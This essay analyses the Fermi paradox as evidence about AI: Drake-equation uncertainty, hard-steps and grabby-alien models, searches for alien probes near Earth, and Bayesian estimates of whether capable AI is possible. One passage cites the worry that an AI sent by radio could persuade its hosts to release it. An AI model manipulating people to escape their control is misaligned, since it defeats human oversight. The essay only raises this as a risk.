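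Garrett's proposal allows different disasters to stop different civilisations, as long as each one is stopped. If one civilisation in 1,000 escaped each of three dangers (war, a dependent AI and an AI with a narrow goal), and the dangers were independent, only one in a billion would escape all three. Fifty million civilisations would then probably leave no probes. But this assumes that each danger is 99.9 per cent fatal, and nobody has any evidence for that. The dangers are also unlikely to be independent, because a species careful enough to control its weapons would probably be careful with its AI too.

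### An empty sky and the risk on Earth

From Earth, a civilisation that died without leaving any machines looks the same as one that never existed. The absence of alien machines is therefore little evidence against AI disasters that leave nothing behind, which may have killed nearly every civilisation before ours or none. The forum post *Why I am not too worried about AIpocalypse* argues that this absence is a reason not to fear AI that consumes ever more resources, but allows that civilisations may destroy themselves in other ways.

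The lack of any sign of aliens doesn't show that AI commonly destroys civilisations. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) argues that the science is so uncertain that we could easily be alone, and that the paradox gives no grounds for pessimism about human survival. Garrett cites the lack of signals as a reason to regulate AI strictly, but the case for regulation has to be based on what AI does on Earth.

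AI that spreads should have left traces, so finding none seems more reassuring. But if it had arrived long ago, there might be nobody here to notice, as with Kipping's infected galaxies. Such AI might also give little warning. Commenters on *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter*, the LessWrong version of Lewis's post, point out that machines crossing the Galaxy at 99.9 per cent of the speed of light would arrive only about 100 years after the light from their departure. Most civilisations that had not yet met such machines would therefore see no sign of them, even if they were common.

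How much reassurance is left depends on how one counts the observers who could exist under each hypothesis. *SIA doomsday* (Grace, 2010) gives more weight to possible worlds with more observers, and concludes that much of the filter probably lies ahead of us. By Lewis's trade-off, that would raise the risk from disasters that leave nothing behind, and AI that spreads would account for less of the danger.

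## Whether anyone arose early enough and near enough to reach Earth

The Hart–Tipler argument fails at its first premise if no civilisation arose before us and within reach of Earth. It also fails if other civilisations have sent machines that are still on the way.

### Why best guesses mislead

Astronomers know two factors in the Drake equation fairly well, the rate at which stars form and the share with planets, but nobody knows how often life begins. Most people who use the equation to estimate *N*, the number of detectable civilisations in the Galaxy, still put in a best guess for every factor. Their published estimates range from 0.0003 to 100 million, and nearly two thirds are above 100.

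*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord, uses a toy example to explain what is wrong with this. Suppose that nine factors multiply to give the chance that a star produces a civilisation, and that each is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 0.2. The best guess for each is 0.1, so the best guess for the product is one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have 100 civilisations, and the chance of it having none is e⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴.

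When the three researchers instead repeatedly drew each factor at random from its range, 21 per cent of the galaxies came out empty. The average is still 100 civilisations per galaxy because a minority of very crowded galaxies, some with thousands, pull it up, but the median is only about nine. If all nine factors are 0.05 instead of 0.1, the expected number drops from 100 to 0.2. The best-guess calculation is wrong to treat 100 as a known figure, because it is an average over possibilities that include many empty galaxies.

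### The chance that humanity is alone

Sandberg, Drexler and Ord then did the same with the real equation. They first drew each factor at random from the guesses in the literature. The average *N* was 53 million, but in 30 per cent of draws *N* fell below one, which they treat as being alone in the Galaxy.

They also chose their own ranges, and for most factors they made every power of ten within the range equally likely. For example, a civilisation might stay detectable for anywhere from 100 to ten billion years. For the origin of life they used a far wider spread, with a median of one origin per habitable planet and a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. These ranges gave an average *N* of 27 million but a median of 0.32. The table shows the resulting chances of being alone and how they change with different kinds of evidence.

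| Evidence taken into account | Alone in the Galaxy | Alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 38% |
| No civilisation found at 1,000 stars | 53% | 39% |
| No civilisation within about 60 light-years | 57% | 42% |
| No galaxy-wide energy use in a survey of 100,000 galaxies | 66% | 54% |
| No lasting settlement has reached our part of the Galaxy | 99.6% | 85% |

The failure to detect signals hardly changes the estimated chance that we are alone in the Galaxy, because astronomers have examined so few stars. The absence of settlers raises it a great deal, but only if civilisations are able to settle the Galaxy. The paper allows for this with a chance of "systematic failure", which covers the possibility that such travel is technically impossible. If that chance is one half, the paper's formula gives about a 67 per cent chance that we are alone, instead of 99.6 per cent.

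Because probes could outlast their makers, they could have come from any other detectable civilisation that has ever arisen in the Galaxy. A rough calculation from the same ranges gives about a 44 per cent chance, before considering any evidence, that there has never been one. In that case, no AI was ever launched towards us from within the Galaxy, most likely because life hardly ever begins. Accounting for the lack of settlers cuts the median estimate for the origin of life by a factor of about 10³⁷, but leaves the median lifetime of civilisations almost unchanged.

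The weak point is the spread of 50 orders of magnitude, which rests partly on an old model of protein folding. In that model, a protein tries shapes at random and would need more than 10²⁰⁰ times the age of the universe to find the right one. Real proteins fold quickly because evolution has selected ones that do. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord regard any similar shortcut before life began as speculative, but some unknown chemistry may have provided one. The wide spread also mainly adds weight to the possibility that life is rare, because the fraction of habitable planets where life begins cannot exceed one but can be arbitrarily small.

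With a standard deviation of five orders of magnitude instead of 50, the 44 per cent falls to about 7 per cent. So the general lesson about best guesses is sound, but the chance of being alone depends heavily on how uncertain we are about the origin of life. The paper concedes that its case for rare life, as opposed to short-lived civilisations, could fail if the uncertainty about the earlier factors were below seven orders of magnitude. It also treats the factors as independent, though allowing for two possible links between them, the spread of life between planets and gamma-ray bursts, made only a modest difference.

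### Carter's hard steps

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter tried to use the date at which humans appeared to infer how likely intelligence is to evolve. The Earth is about five billion years old, and the Sun will shine steadily for about ten billion in all. Carter saw no reason why evolution should take about as long as a star's lifetime. If intelligence usually evolved much faster than that, we should expect to find ourselves on a younger Earth. Carter preferred the explanation that it usually takes far longer, so most planets never produce it and the few that do tend to produce it late.

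He supposed that evolution has to pass through several hard steps, each of which would usually take longer than a planet stays habitable. If a step takes *a* years on average, the chance of completing it within a much shorter time *t* is about *t*/*a*. For *n* such steps in a fixed order, the chance is

*P*(*t*) ≈ *t*ⁿ / (*n*! × *a*₁ × *a*₂ × … × *a*ₙ)

The chance therefore grows as *t* to the power *n*. With six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable twice as long is 64 times as likely to produce a civilisation. Medical researchers have used the same model for cancer since 1953. Cancer typically requires six or seven unlikely mutations in one cell, and data on cancer confirm the power law.

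On the rare planets that complete all the steps in time, the steps tend to be evenly spaced, however difficult each one is. If *n* steps fit into a window of length *T*, the average gap between them, and between the last step and the end of the window, is *T*/(*n* + 1). *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) uses this to estimate *n*. It puts the Earth's window at 5.4 billion years, of which 1.1 billion remain. If the remaining time is a typical gap, there were about four hard steps. If the 0.4 billion years before life appeared is a typical gap, there were about 12. The paper uses six as a middle estimate, while *Multiverse Predictions for Habitability* (Sandora, 2019) uses four. Carter had allowed only one or two, because he thought the Earth would stay habitable for another five billion years.

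The spacing of the steps that led to intelligence on Earth is not evidence of how rare intelligence is. If there were six steps and each took 100 billion years on average, about one habitable planet in 29 billion would complete them within 5.4 billion years. If each step took ten times as long, that fraction would be a million times smaller, but the steps on a successful planet would have the same spacing. The Earth's record is therefore compatible with both a Galaxy with several senders and a universe with almost none.

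### Waiting for oxygen

Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, question whether there were any hard steps. They examine five popular candidates: the origins of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals and humans. As far as anyone knows, each happened only once on Earth, which is the main reason for thinking them improbable.

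But a step can look unique without being unlikely. It may have happened several times, with only one lineage surviving. *Paulinella*, for example, is an amoeba that acquired its own photosynthetic structures about 100 million years ago, independently of the ancestor of plants. Biologists know of only three photosynthetic species of it, and if a similar group had arisen and died out a billion years ago, nobody would know. The first lineage to take a step may also have used up the opportunity for others, or changed the planet so that nothing could repeat it. For instance, life probably began when the air had no oxygen, and living things later added it.

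Mills and colleagues attribute the late arrival of humans to oxygen. People need at least 53 to 59 per cent of today's oxygen level to live permanently, and open fires need about 88 per cent. The air reached such levels for good only about 400 million years ago, after 91 per cent of the Earth's history. Complex cells and animals probably could not have arisen before about 2.2 billion years ago, when the air first held any lasting oxygen. If this is right, humans appeared fairly soon after the Earth could support them, and Carter's reason for rejecting fast evolution no longer holds.

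Mills and colleagues do not claim to have disproved the hard-steps model. They acknowledge that oxygen might rise more slowly on other planets, or never, and that if its rise on Earth was lucky, it would be a hard step too, though a geological one. Oxygen also cannot explain the timing of the first two steps, which took place without it. They suggest other conditions for those, such as the end of sterilising meteorite impacts and perhaps the cooling of the oceans. Their argument is therefore strongest for the later steps and does little to reduce the uncertainty about the origin of life.

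If life begins easily and oxygen usually follows, some planets should have oxygenated faster than Earth did and produced civilisations billions of years before ours. Any AI those civilisations launched would have had plenty of time to arrive. The absence of probes is therefore harder to explain under Mills and colleagues' alternative than under the hard-steps model, which explains it easily.

### Whether senders in the Galaxy had time

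Ellery cites an estimate that the median civilisation in the Galaxy is about 1.7 billion years old, and argues that such civilisations, or evidence of them, should be here by now. The estimate assumes that civilisations became steadily more common once gamma-ray bursts stopped sterilising the Galaxy, about five billion years ago. It gives the likely age of civilisations if any exist, so it is not evidence that any do.

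Hard steps make little difference to that age. If the chance of a civilisation having arisen grows as the sixth power of the time since the Big Bang, half of those that have arisen so far are more than 1.5 billion years old. Only about one in 200 is younger than 11 million years, the time probes in the earlier worked example need to cross the Galaxy. At Voyager's speed, a crossing takes about 1.8 billion years, and more than half of the civilisations would be too young to have finished one. So unless probes are very slow, "not yet" is a good explanation within the Galaxy only if very few civilisations ever arose there.

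### Rare in the Galaxy, common within reach

If machines can cross between galaxies, they could have reached Earth from outside the Milky Way. A front that set out five billion years ago at a tenth of the speed of light could have come from 500 million light-years away, even ignoring the expansion of space. At the density of galaxies that Kipping assumes, about 150,000 galaxies lie within that distance. If one galaxy in 1,000 had produced a sender by then, the Milky Way would very probably have had none, but about 150 senders would have been close enough to reach us.

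Ivliev's claim that there are no senders covers only part of our own Galaxy. If machines can travel fast between galaxies, it would have to cover a vastly larger region, which is why Kipping's limit on how often expansion starts is so strict.

The chance that nobody arose early enough to reach us is lower for the larger region than for the Galaxy, but how much lower depends on how wide the uncertainty is. With Sandberg, Drexler and Ord's spread of 50 orders of magnitude, it falls only from about 44 per cent to about 41 per cent. With a spread of five orders of magnitude, it falls from about 7 per cent to about 1 per cent.

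### A universe that is filling up

Hanson and colleagues think that expanding civilisations exist but most have not reached us yet. Their reason is that humans seem to have appeared surprisingly early. About 95 per cent of stars last longer than the Sun, some of them about 2,000 times as long. If a civilisation requires six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long can have up to a million times the chance of producing one, so most civilisations should arise in the distant future. If planets can stay habitable for more than a trillion years, humans are among the earliest 1 per cent. Even if no planet stays habitable beyond ten billion years, we are among the earliest 11 per cent.

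Hanson and colleagues explain this with a deadline. If some civilisations expand and take over the universe, civilisations like ours can arise only before that happens. They call the expanders "grabby". In their model, each expander spreads in every direction at the same speed, visibly changes the region it controls, and stops only when it meets another. The chance that one has started in a given place by time *t* is (*t*/*k*)ⁿ, unless another has already taken the place. The model has three parameters:

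- The power *n* comes from the number of hard steps in the Earth's history. They use six, and consider 3 to 12 plausible.
- The timescale *k* sets how common expanders are. To fit it, they assume that humans might start expanding within about ten million years, and that the present date is a typical one for an expander to start.
- The speed *s* comes from the empty sky. Slow expanders would appear as huge altered patches, much larger than the full Moon, and nobody has seen any.

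One objection to the second fit is that humans have not expanded and may never do so. Hanson and colleagues reply that a person on a strange planet can estimate its gravity from how high they could jump, without jumping. This reply is reasonable if humans could expand, but it would fail if some universal obstacle prevented everyone from expanding.

"If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare" estimates that a civilisation that goes on to colonise other galaxies starts in about one galaxy in a million, and that such civilisations already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe. If our descendants expanded too, they would meet one in roughly 200 million to two billion years. If advanced life requires six hard steps (unlikely evolutionary transitions) and civilisations expand at half the speed of light, the middle half of the meeting times runs from 0.49 to 2.2 billion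 years. With 12 hard steps and three quarters of the speed of light, the range is 0.19 to 0.88 billion years. If nothing leaves Earth, the meeting takes at least twice as long because the aliens have to cover the whole distance. On this account, an alien AI may well exist and be on its way here.

### Why fast expanders arrive almost unseen

Suppose an expansion starts *d* light-years away and moves at a fraction *u* of the speed of light. Ignoring the expansion of space, its light reaches us after *d* years and its front after *d*/*u* years, so the warning time is

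*d* × (1/*u* − 1)

Colonisers setting out from a billion light-years away would give us a billion years of warning if they travelled at half the speed of light, about 110 million at nine tenths, and only 10 million at 99 per cent.

A selection effect makes such a sight even rarer. At any given time, the region where an expansion is visible but has not yet arrived is a shell around its starting point. If the expansion travels at a fraction *u* of the speed of light, this shell holds 1 − *u*³ of the space its light has crossed. That is 88 per cent at half the speed of light, 27 per cent at nine tenths and 3 per cent at 99 per cent. A very fast expansion has therefore already reached almost everywhere it is visible, so no new civilisation is there to see it.

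The fact that we see no expanders is strong evidence against slow ones but weak evidence against fast ones. Hanson and colleagues find that speeds below about a third of the speed of light fit this observation very badly, and that seeing none becomes the likelier outcome only above about three quarters of the speed of light. Their own example at half the speed of light fits the observation uneasily, because at least three quarters of new expanders in it can already see another.

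### Quiet neighbours

Most civilisations might never expand. Hanson and colleagues calculate how many of these quiet civilisations there must be for every expanding one before we should expect even one quiet civilisation to have existed in our Galaxy. With six hard steps and expansion near the speed of light, the ratio must exceed 10,000. To expect one that is active now and lasts a million years, it must exceed ten million. At half the speed of light, the first figure is about an eighth as large and the second about a quarter.

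"If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare" calls quiet aliens rare because high ratios of quiet civilisations to expanding ones seem depressing, and would mean that humans have almost no chance of expanding. But if capable AI is extremely hard to build, a ratio of 10,000 to one is quite believable, and the Galaxy may have had silent civilisations that never launched anything. If nobody can build capable AI, and living crews cannot spread either, then no civilisation expands, and the early arrival of humans needs another explanation.

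### Olson's earlier model and the objections

Jay Olson had already modelled such expansion in *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations* (2014). In the version he uses in *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations* (2020), every expansion has the same speed *v*, and new ones appear at a rate

*f*(*t*) = *α* × *F*(*t*)

where *α* is the number that appear per cubic billion light-years per billion years, and *F*(*t*) is a curve that describes how the rate changes over the history of the universe. Olson then calculates the share of space that remains empty in the same way as Kipping.

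Like Hanson and colleagues, Olson estimates the speed from the empty sky and the rate from the assumption that humans live at a typical date. But he has to supply the whole curve *F*(*t*), while they need only the power *n*. In *Estimates for the number of visible galaxy-spanning civilizations* (2015), he calls his appearance rate a rough approximation and lists the assumption of uniform behaviour among the model's limits. He finds, though, that his conclusions hold under substantial changes to the curve. He also notes that his modelling is consistent with no expanders existing.

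If Mills and colleagues are right that there were no hard steps, Hanson and colleagues would lose the basis for their power law and much of the puzzle about why humans arose so early. They would then lose their reason for believing in expanders. Olson's equations would still describe how expanders spread, but they include no comparable argument that expanders exist.

The puzzle also shrinks if small, long-lived stars are bad places for life. Their planets may lose their atmospheres early or suffer violent flares. Hanson and colleagues reply that life might develop differently than it did on Earth, for example on ocean worlds, where most of these problems matter little. Nobody knows whether a technological species could arise on such a world. An intelligent species that lived under water could not make fire, so it might never smelt metal or build a probe.

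Hanson and colleagues call their model "plausibly over-simplified". It spreads galaxies evenly through space, approximates the expansion of the universe with a simple power law, and gives every expander the same speed. They suggest that later versions could let parts of an expansion stop or die out. If that happened often, machines heading towards Earth might never arrive.

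## Whether machines have reached the Solar System unnoticed

The Hart–Tipler argument also fails if machines have already arrived unnoticed. A machine that had taken the planets apart would be obvious, but a car-sized scout would be easy to miss because astronomers have looked for such objects in only a few places.

### Where a probe might wait

Freitas (1983), in *If They Are Here, Where Are They?*, assumed that makers advanced enough to send a probe could ensure either that we found it or that we never did. Since nobody has found one, he considered only probes whose makers did not care whether we found them. Such a probe would need a telescope 3 to 30 metres across to see signs of intelligent activity on the ground from a safe orbit. It would have to be at least 0.2 to 20 metres across to survive meteoroids for 100,000 to a million years without defences. He chose 1 to 10 metres as a reasonable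 size to search for. A probe that could repair itself and did not need to watch the ground might be much smaller.

Few orbits near the Earth last long enough for an old probe to still be there, because air drag brings down low satellites and the Moon's gravity disturbs high ones. Regions around the Lagrangian points, where the pull of two bodies lets a third keep its position relative to both, are among the better places. In 1979 Freitas and Valdes took 81 photographs around L4 and L5, the two points that form equal-sided triangles with the Earth and the Moon (*A Search for Natural or Artificial Objects*, 1980). They found nothing as large and reflective as the American space station Skylab, and called the search preliminary.

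Valdes and Freitas (1983), in *A Search for Objects near the Earth-Moon Lagrangian Points*, followed with 137 plates of greater sensitivity and again found nothing. At L3, L4 and L5 they could detect objects 1 to 3 metres across, if these were as reflective as the Moon's surface. Nearer the Moon the limit was 3 to 30 metres, or about double that for objects moving with the Moon. A probe a quarter as reflective would have to be twice as large to be detected. Freitas estimated that, even with a generous allowance for earlier searches, 90 per cent of the stable region around the Earth remained unexamined.

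Surveys for dangerous asteroids have since improved on this. In 2020 one of them found a faint object, 2020 SO, that turned out to be a rocket stage about 10 metres long, launched in 1966. Sunlight changed its path more than it would have changed a rock's, and its spectrum matched that of steel. Astronomers can therefore recognise an artificial object of this size if it passes close to the Earth, but they do not monitor every orbit where one might be.

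### How complete the searches are

Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu (2011), in *On the likelihood of non-terrestrial artifacts in the Solar System*, estimated how much a failed search should reassure us. Suppose that someone thinks a region equally likely to contain a probe or not, and then searches a share *s* of it, well enough to see any probe there, without finding one. The chance that the region is empty is then

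*P* = 1 / (2 − *s*)

The table gives their rough estimates of *s* for probes 1 to 10 metres across, and the chances that follow from the formula.

| Place | Share searched | Chance that it is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Earth | 0.7 to 1 | 77 to 100% |
| Moon | at most 0.5 | at most 67% |
| Mars | at most 0.1 | at most 53% |
| Lagrangian points, asteroid belt and Kuiper belt | at most 0.001 | about 50% |

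The 50 per cent in the last row is the starting assumption, which the searches have hardly changed. That row seems too pessimistic for the Earth–Moon points, where Valdes and Freitas could detect objects of the right size, but it is hard to dispute for the asteroid belt. *The Nine Axes of Merit for Technosignature Searches* (2019) calls the completeness of Solar System searches "extremely low" and adds that existing instruments could do many searches that nobody has done.

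The formula in effect applies to a single probe, but a replicator might have left many. If *k* probes are scattered at random, the chance of missing them all is (1 − *s*)ᵏ. With *s* at 0.001, a search would miss a single probe 99.9 per cent of the time, but it would miss all of 10,000 probes only about once in 22,000 attempts. Finding nothing in even a very incomplete search is therefore evidence against a swarm, as long as the searchers would have recognised a probe.

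### The Moon and the asteroids near Earth

The Moon has no weather, so it should preserve a machine much longer than the Earth would. NASA's Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter has photographed the Moon's surface at a resolution of half a metre, and in 2013 Paul Davies and Robert Wagner proposed searching these images for artefacts and signs of mining. Ellery describes tests of software that flags unusual features in the images. It picked out the landing sites of Apollo 12 and 17 and the place where Apollo 13's rocket stage crashed. Automated methods can also raise false alarms. An earlier one flagged parts of Mars as possibly artificial.

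Ellery considers the Moon mapped well enough to rule out artefacts on its surface. Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu were more cautious, because the Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter was still mapping the Moon in 2011 and because a ten-metre satellite and a ten-metre boulder would look alike in its pictures. The second reason still applies, since at half a metre per pixel a probe one metre across covers about four pixels.

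The physicist James Benford suggests looking further out, at the asteroids that share the Earth's orbit around the Sun. One of them could give a probe raw material, somewhere to anchor and camouflage close to a living planet. *On the discovery of meteoritic mineral Zolenskyite* (2025) quotes his proposal for a version of the Drake equation that counts artefacts instead of radio signals. An artefact can last long after it stops working, whereas a radio search succeeds only while somebody is transmitting. But Ellery points out that the asteroids' orbits stay stable for less than a million years, so an older probe must have moved repeatedly or drifted away.

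Astronomers have searched Earth's orbit mainly for natural objects. *A CCD search for Lagrangian asteroids of the Earth-Sun system* reports 1994 observations that could detect dark asteroids about 350 metres across. An equally dark probe 3.5 metres across would reflect only a ten-thousandth as much light.

### Why asteroid mining could look natural

A probe that mined asteroids and then moved on might leave traces, but Ellery thinks we would have trouble recognising them. A machine that has to make everything it uses would benefit from recycling its chemicals and wasting little, and any waste it did leave could resemble ordinary minerals. For example, treating olivine with hot water produces serpentine, and treating feldspar with acid produces kaolin clay, but both also form naturally. Digging would leave scars and rubble, but so do collisions, and many asteroids are already loose heaps of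 rubble. Abandoned machines would be much clearer evidence, but a replicator would probably repair them or use them for parts.

The assumption of little waste is a strong one. In the lunar factory NASA's team designed, each ton of machinery required 45 tons of soil, so nearly all the soil would be left over. This waste would be crushed and chemically altered, though a telescope on Earth might not reveal that.

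Working machinery would be easier to find because it gives off heat. *An infrared search in our solar system* proposed screening asteroid data from the IRAS satellite for objects with unusual infrared spectra, which might be space stations or processing plants. Such a search could not find a factory that had shut down long ago.

### A thorium reactor on the Moon

Ellery expects a probe to do most of its manufacturing on a large moon rather than on asteroids. Asteroids differ in composition and follow separate orbits, and their gravity is too weak to hold loose material in place. The Moon has aluminium and silicon in its highlands and iron and titanium in its dark plains, and a probe could bring in nickel, cobalt and tungsten from asteroids.

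A lunar night lasts two weeks, so Ellery proposes nuclear power. He prefers thorium as the fuel, because the Moon has nearly four times as much of it as uranium. The process would work like this:

1. The probe extracts thorium-232 and puts it in a reactor, with some uranium or plutonium to supply the first neutrons.
2. A thorium nucleus absorbs a neutron and, after two radioactive decays, becomes uranium-233.
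3. The uranium-233 splits, which releases energy and more neutrons.
4. The fragments decay into stable or very long-lived nuclei, among them neodymium-144 and barium-137.

The reactor therefore uses up thorium and adds neodymium and barium. Its waste should have unusually low ratios of thorium-232 to neodymium-144 and to barium-137.

Oklo in Gabon provides a natural precedent. Groundwater there concentrated uranium until the deposit became a working nuclear reactor about 1.8 billion years ago. Scientists recognised it because some of the uranium contained as little as 0.44 per cent uranium-235, instead of the usual 0.72 per cent. Such a trace can outlast any machine on the Moon's surface. Ellery expects small impacts to destroy and bury a machine there within 40 to 80 million years on average.

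How easily anyone could find the trace depends on how much fuel the probe used. In Ellery's scenario, one seed factory grows in six and a half years into 1.5 million factory modules, which need about 3 terawatts of electricity, roughly as much as all of humanity uses, and burn almost 4,000 tonnes of thorium a year. His figures suggest that this would leave only a local signature, although he expects a widespread one. He estimates that the lunar crust holds about 10¹³ tonnes of thorium, so a thousand years of such industry would consume less than a millionth of it. Only the reactors and waste dumps would look strange, and somebody would have to sample the right spot to find them.

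The two ratios are also weaker evidence than the uranium at Oklo. Cooling molten rock partly separates different elements such as thorium, neodymium and barium, so their proportions vary naturally. Isotopes of a single element separate much less. Natural neodymium is about 27 per cent neodymium-142, which fission hardly produces, so a sample with plenty of neodymium-144 but very little neodymium-142 would be hard to explain without a reactor.

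Ellery adds that a probe might have buried a gift, such as a universal constructor, in return for what it took. He would look among asteroid metals under the lunar surface, where only a species able to mine the Moon could reach it. This is a guess about motives, and no search so far could have tested it.

### The case of 3I/ATLAS

In July 2025 a telescope in Chile discovered 3I/ATLAS, the third known object to enter the Solar System from interstellar space. The Harvard astrophysicist Avi Loeb suggested that it might be artificial, although he thought a natural origin more likely. He pointed out that its path lay within five degrees of the plane of the planets' orbits, which would happen by chance for only about one path in 260. He also thought it suspicious that the object gave off nickel vapour with little iron.

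Loeb chose the one-in-260 coincidence after seeing the object, which had many other features that might have been unusual, so it is less impressive than if he had named it in advance. Astronomers had already observed nickel vapour around ordinary comets. 3I/ATLAS also developed a tail and released carbon dioxide, water and cyanide, as comets do. Radio telescopes detected no artificial signal from it, and in November 2025 NASA scientists said that it was a comet.

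Its discovery does little to rule out visiting probes, because the object was at least hundreds of metres across and surrounded by bright dust. A bare ten-metre craft at the same distance would have been far too faint to see.

### Waste heat and quiet machines

Machines that used most of a star's light would have to release the energy as heat, which infrared telescopes could detect. According to Ellery, searches with the satellites IRAS and ISO found no Dyson spheres. The G-HAT project, led by the astronomer Jason Wright, used NASA's WISE satellite to examine about 100,000 galaxies. In 2015 the team reported that none converted more than 85 per cent of its starlight into such heat. About 50 might convert more than half, but dust warmed by young stars produces a similar glow.

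A project called Hephaistos examined about five million individual stars and in 2024 listed seven candidates with unexplained infrared light. Michael Garrett, who proposed AI as the Great Filter, and two colleagues then found radio sources close to three of them. These sources were probably dusty galaxies far behind the stars, and sharper observations in 2025 supported this for one of the three. Background galaxies may also explain the other four candidates, and nobody has confirmed that any of the seven is artificial.

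Ivliev predicts that surveys like these will find nothing even if machines have spread widely. He expects an AI to expand slowly, because uncontrolled copying is dangerous, and to leave weak traces such as local probes, small-scale mining and stores of biological material. Even Ellery's lunar industry, at 30 per cent efficiency, would release only about 10 terawatts of heat, less than a ten-trillionth of the Sun's output. G-HAT would not detect such industries even if every star in a galaxy had one.

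But the prediction undermines Ivliev's own conclusion that no old civilisation within reach ever built such machines. He infers this from the absence of even quiet artefacts, but the quieter the machines are, the harder it is to know that they are absent. His inference is reasonable for a dense network of working stations, but weak for a single archive on an asteroid that no spacecraft has visited.

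### An AI sent by radio

An AI might also travel as information. A sender could transmit a program and instructions for building a computer to run it, and rely on curious listeners to follow them. At a million bits a second, the description of NASA's lunar factory would take about three days to send, and a one-terabyte program about three months. A message may not require fewer resources than a replicating probe, since the sender has to build only the first probe, but it travels at the speed of light.

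Michael Hippke and John Learned argued in 2018 that nobody could be certain a complex message from extraterrestrials was safe, because it might contain an AI that could persuade the people running it to release it.

In von Neumann's terms, however, the sender supplies a description but no constructor, so the signal has no effect unless someone on the planet can receive the program and run it. Nobody on Earth could have done so before humans detected radio waves from space in the 1930s and built electronic computers in the 1940s. The billions of years in which no machine took over the Earth are therefore evidence against probes, which need no help on arrival, but not against AI sent by radio.

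We could have detected an AI transmitted as a signal only in the past few decades, and astronomers have listened to only small parts of the sky for short periods. If a sender waited for signs of our technology, its reply to the first strong broadcasts of the 1930s could have arrived by now only from within about 45 light-years. Signals also cannot spread an AI through an empty galaxy unless probes go ahead to build receivers, because otherwise each destination needs a technological civilisation.

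### A converted Solar System and a hidden scout

The planets and the asteroid belt are still here, which rules out the past arrival of machines that convert everything they reach. A 433-ton seed factory that doubled its mass every year, the pace NASA's team proposed for the Moon, would match the mass of the asteroid belt in about 52 years. An unrestrained replicator that arrived at any time in the past four billion years would have finished long ago. Because a dismantled planet would not re-form, this evidence covers almost the whole history of the Solar System.

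The evidence against scouts covers much less. A bright probe several metres across at L4 or L5 in the early 1980s would probably have shown up on Valdes and Freitas's plates. Nobody would have noticed a similar probe in the asteroid belt, working or not. A probe that shut down 500 million years ago would probably be underground now if it was on the Moon, and erosion and the movement of the crust could have destroyed it if it was on Earth. A dormant probe sends no signals and gives off only the heat it absorbs from the Sun, like any rock. Tipler expected the machines' debris to fill the asteroid belt, but nobody has surveyed the belt closely enough to find debris a few metres across.

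## What the absence of visitors says about the possibility of AI

No machine has dismantled the Solar System, and nobody has found an alien probe in it, though searches have been limited. Some writers take this absence as evidence that nobody can build an AI capable of making the trip.

### Dougan's inference

The clearest published version of the argument is a corollary in Dougan's *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations* (2026), which proposes that intelligent species die out because they stop having enough children. Dougan expects this of any species that has reached the top of its food chain, reduced infant deaths, invented contraception and become comfortable. He projects that human fertility will settle at about 1.35 children per woman, below the 2.1 needed for a stable population. In this projection, the population peaks at 10.3 billion in 2084, falls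 to a billion by 2300 and drops below 10,000 around the year 3000.

Machines might outlast their makers, so Dougan asks why none are colonising the Galaxy. He suggests that machines will not become conscious, "otherwise we would see them colonising the universe", and will remain tools that stop when nobody is left to use them. He calls this a plausible answer and does not claim to have proved it.

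Set out in steps, the inference is:

1. If machines can become conscious, some earlier civilisation built conscious machines.
2. Conscious machines would outlast their makers and spread through the Galaxy.
3. If they had spread, we would see them.
4. We see none.
5. So machines cannot become conscious.

The first three steps are at best probable. The first fails if no intelligent life arose before us close enough to reach Earth, the second if the machines broke down or stayed at home, and the third if they sent only scouts that are hard to detect. The absence of machines can therefore make the conclusion more likely but cannot prove it.

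### From consciousness to capability

The inference also assumes that only a conscious machine would keep running without its makers. But a machine that could power, repair and copy itself would do so whether or not it was conscious.

If machines can be capable without being conscious, unconscious probes should have come even if conscious ones are impossible, so the absence of probes is almost no evidence about whether machines can be conscious. If capability does require consciousness, the absence is evidence against the possibility of both capable and conscious machines, but we cannot infer from it that capability requires consciousness.

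Dougan's scenario makes the assumption harder to accept. As the population shrinks, his machines take over service and production, and they keep the remaining people comfortable enough that birth rates never recover. By his figures, this continues for about 900 years, until machines are doing nearly all the work for fewer than 10,000 people. Those machines would need almost no human help with mining, manufacturing and repair. For the assumption to hold, every civilisation would have to build machines that could run nearly everything for a few thousand people but could run nothing once those people were gone.

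An older version of the inference does not involve consciousness. *The Great Filter is early, or AI is hard* starts from the claim that AI, once developed, could easily colonise the universe, so whatever stops civilisations must stop them before they develop it. If AI is easy to build, humans may be about to build it, so the obstacle must lie in our past. The post concludes only that the filter is early, AI is hard, or both, and AI could be hard without being impossible.

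### The inference in Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule says how far an observation should change the probability of a hypothesis. Let *p* be the probability that capable AI is impossible, before taking the absence of AI visitors into account. If it is impossible, the absence is certain. If it is possible, the absence still has some chance *s*. The new probability that capable AI is impossible is then

*P* = *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*s*)

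There are two ways for AI to be possible and nobody to have come:

*s* = *q* + (1 − *q*)*r*

Here *q* is the chance that no earlier civilisation arose within reach of Earth, and *r* is the chance that, if some did, none spread machines this far.

Suppose that *p* is 5 per cent. If someone thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that we had no predecessors within reach, and a 20 per cent chance that any predecessors all failed to spread here, then *q* = 0.5, *r* = 0.2 and *s* = 0.6. The absence of visitors should then raise their probability of impossibility from 5 to about 8 per cent. Someone who thinks *s* is 0.01 should raise it to about 84 per cent.

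These two people could agree on everything about computers and brains and still choose different values of *s*, because they disagree about astronomy, biology and how civilisations behave. To set *s* at 0.01, a person has to be at least 99 per cent sure that a civilisation arose early enough and near enough to have reached Earth by now, and about as sure that at least one such civilisation would have sent machines here.

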